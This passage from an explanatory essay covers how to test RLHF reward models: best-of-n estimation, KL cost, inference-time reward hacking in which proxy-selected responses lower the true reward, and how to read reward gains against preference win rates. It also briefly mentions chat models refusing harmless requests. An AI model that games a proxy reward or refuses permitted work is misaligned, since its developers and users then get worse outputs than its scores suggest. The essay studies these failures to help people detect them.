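The gain did appear outside the reward model, and instruction-following and maths scores moved by no more than 1.3 points. But the judge in the outside test was a language model, not a person, and the prompts were the same ones used for the held-out score. If Chang and colleagues picked the released checkpoint by its score on those prompts, the win rates are somewhat too high. These gains are also about twice the size that the 500-judgement test can reliably detect, so they are weak evidence about whether a held-out reward score can be trusted for a gain as small as 20 Elo.

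The same team's attempts to use prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, failed. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model couldn't score those prompts reliably.

### Testing the reward model before training

A developer can check whether a reward model picks better responses before running any reinforcement learning. She samples several responses to each prompt from the reference model, has people rate them, and calculates how good the responses would be if she always kept the one out of n that the reward model scored highest.

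The obvious way is to draw n responses, keep the winner, rate it and repeat. The estimator that OpenAI describes gets more out of the same ratings by considering every possible group of n at once. Suppose there are N rated responses to a prompt, ranked from worst (1) to best (N) by proxy score, and g_k is the rating of the response ranked k. That response wins a group of n if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible groups. (C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N.) The estimated rating under best-of-n is therefore

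Σ g_k · C(k−1, n−1) / C(N, n), summed over k from n to N.

For example, suppose four responses have ratings of 2, 5, 9 and 6 out of 10, in order of rising proxy score.

| n | Weights on the four ratings | Estimated rating | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 6.83 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 6.75 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6.00 | 0.64 |

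Choosing the better of two responses improves quality, but choosing from more than two starts to reduce it, because the response the proxy scores highest isn't the best one. The last column gives the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, log n − (n − 1)/n.

Results for a single prompt are erratic, so the estimate needs to be averaged over many prompts. On the riddle, one proxy's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge" out of 10 samples, an answer about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34 out of 100, and the pothole out of 30,000.

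When a training gain is small, comparing best-of-four responses with single responses is an easier way to check the reward model because the expected difference is larger. Suppose proxy scores and people's ratings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response with the highest proxy score out of four then raises the average rating by about half a standard deviation, and the chosen response beats a single fresh one about 65% of the time. Detecting that takes about 90 comparisons. Training that raised the proxy score by 0.1 standard deviations would give a win rate of 51.4%, which takes about 9,900 comparisons to detect. The best-of-four test can show that people tend to prefer responses with higher proxy scores, but not that they prefer the trained model's responses. In OpenAI's work on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by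 browsing the web, even best-of-four sampling significantly increased human preference for the answers.

The main limitation of best-of-n sampling is that it stays close to the reference model. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching 10 nats requires picking the best of about 60,000 responses. Reinforcement learning can also produce responses that the reference model would almost never write, and best-of-n sampling can't test the proxy on those. A good result is therefore most relevant to the early part of a reinforcement learning run.

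### When the true score falls from the start

A bad result is more decisive, and it does occur. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a gold reward model. They used each proxy to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. In others, any selection lowered it, so the best policy was to ignore the proxy and pick a response at random.

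Khalaf and colleagues repeated the training with 25% random label noise to imitate disagreement between annotators. The rise and fall also appeared with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy ones. Their paper compares the curves but does not quantify the difference, which a rough calculation suggests could be large. If the noise reverses a quarter of the labels, each one carries at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so 10,000 noisy labels carry no more information than about 1,900 clean ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

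That much noise is plausible. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, even a perfect reward model matched individual votes on only about 73% of pairs. But real disagreement falls mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm than on clear ones.

A proxy can also mislead when it is accurate for nearly all responses. In a synthetic test, the researchers made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5% affected, a softer selection rule, tuned using the true reward, did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from n = 50 onwards. Such a fault would barely lower the proxy's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but the best of 50 random responses lands in the top 5% about 92% of the time, so the fault would affect nearly every response the user sees.

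Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so a curve that rises and then falls would never recover. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, let u be a response's percentile by proxy score, and let the true reward be u − 2.5u¹⁰ + 6.6u¹⁰⁰, plus a constant to keep it positive. Its average rises until n = 2, falls until about n = 10 and then rises again. It is therefore safest to treat a falling curve as evidence that selection is harmful only at the strengths tested.

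### Which number should a developer watch?

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem "objective mismatch". They argue that developers tend to assume a numerical link between a reward model's training, the score a policy earns from it and the policy's performance in later evaluations, although each step has its own objective. They trace some familiar faults of chat models, such as refusing harmless requests or seeming lazy, to this assumption. On this view, a rising score reflects only one of these objectives, and developers shouldn't report it as an improvement in the language model.

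In *Preference Learning Made Easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) reach a similar position by starting from what preference data records. A preference dataset shows which of two responses somebody preferred and how often each prompt and response appeared. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only model evaluation consistent with both kinds of information. They also prove that DPO lacks guarantees that come with optimising a win rate directly, so a lower DPO loss needn't mean that people prefer the model more often.

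If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other, so a gain in average score is a gain in average log-odds. Zhang and Ranganath therefore count RLHF among the methods that optimise a form of win rate. But the average log-odds can rise while the tuned model loses most comparisons, as in the earlier case where one response in five got much better and the rest got slightly worse. This reasoning also assumes that the scores are right, an assumption that overoptimisation undermines.

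The same paper also contains the best argument for tracking the objective. Methods that optimise a win rate directly did worse in practice than theory suggests, because they are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted final performance better than the choice of objective did. A developer who looks only at win rates won't know whether a disappointing result came from a bad objective or from poor optimisation, and with a few hundred comparisons she may not be able to detect a change at all.

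These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. A win rate among people is the right measure of whether people prefer the model, and J is the right measure of whether training is working. A judge model's win rate is another proxy, but the optimiser has not been optimising it, so it is worth having even when it is no more accurate than the reward model.

### Reading the two results together

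Suppose a developer has measured J precisely and tested preference separately. In the table, "unclear" means that the preference test's confidence interval includes 50%.

| J | Outside preference | What the developer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Training worked, and the judges in this test prefer the result | Whether they like it for the reason J rose, and whether a rerun would do the same |
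| Up | Unclear | The optimiser raised its own objective | Whether people gain, lose or notice no difference |
| Flat | Up | The judges prefer this checkpoint, unless the result is luck | What caused the preference |
| Flat | Unclear | Neither measure gives evidence of a gain | Whether the recipe, the reward model or the test is at fault |

When a policy does better with both the reward model and the outside judge, the main thing to rule out is a bias the two share. If both favour long answers, a policy that only becomes wordier will do better with both. Human judges can also favour long answers, but then the result at least reflects their own preference.

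A rise in J with an inconclusive preference test is the usual outcome for a small gain. It doesn't justify the claim that the model is better, and it isn't evidence of overoptimisation, which would require a sign that preference had stalled or fallen. The rise in J can still support the claim of a real gain if the developer has a record of how similar rises turned out. Suppose that in four out of five past runs, a rise of this size went with a true win rate of 52%, and in the fifth with 48%. If 500 judgements now give a win rate of 51%, that result is 2.2 times as likely under 52% as under 48%, and the chance that the gain is real goes from 80% to 90%. A measured 49% would lower it to 64%. Most of this confidence comes from the track record, so the past runs need outside tests large enough to show whether each model had improved.

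If J is flat but people clearly prefer the new model, the developer should run a second test on new prompts, since about one in 40 tests of equally good models produces a significant win by chance. If the preference appears again, she can look for something that J doesn't reward. The score and the penalty may have moved by equal amounts, the sampling settings may differ, or the model may have learned something the reward model undervalues, like admitting ignorance. She can release the checkpoint on this evidence, but it gives her no reason to credit the optimiser or to expect further gains from longer training.

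When J is flat and the test is inconclusive, collecting more human comparisons is usually a poor next step. The log already bounds how much the policy can have gained in reward model score, and it is easy to check whether the reward model gives the policy's responses meaningfully different scores at all.
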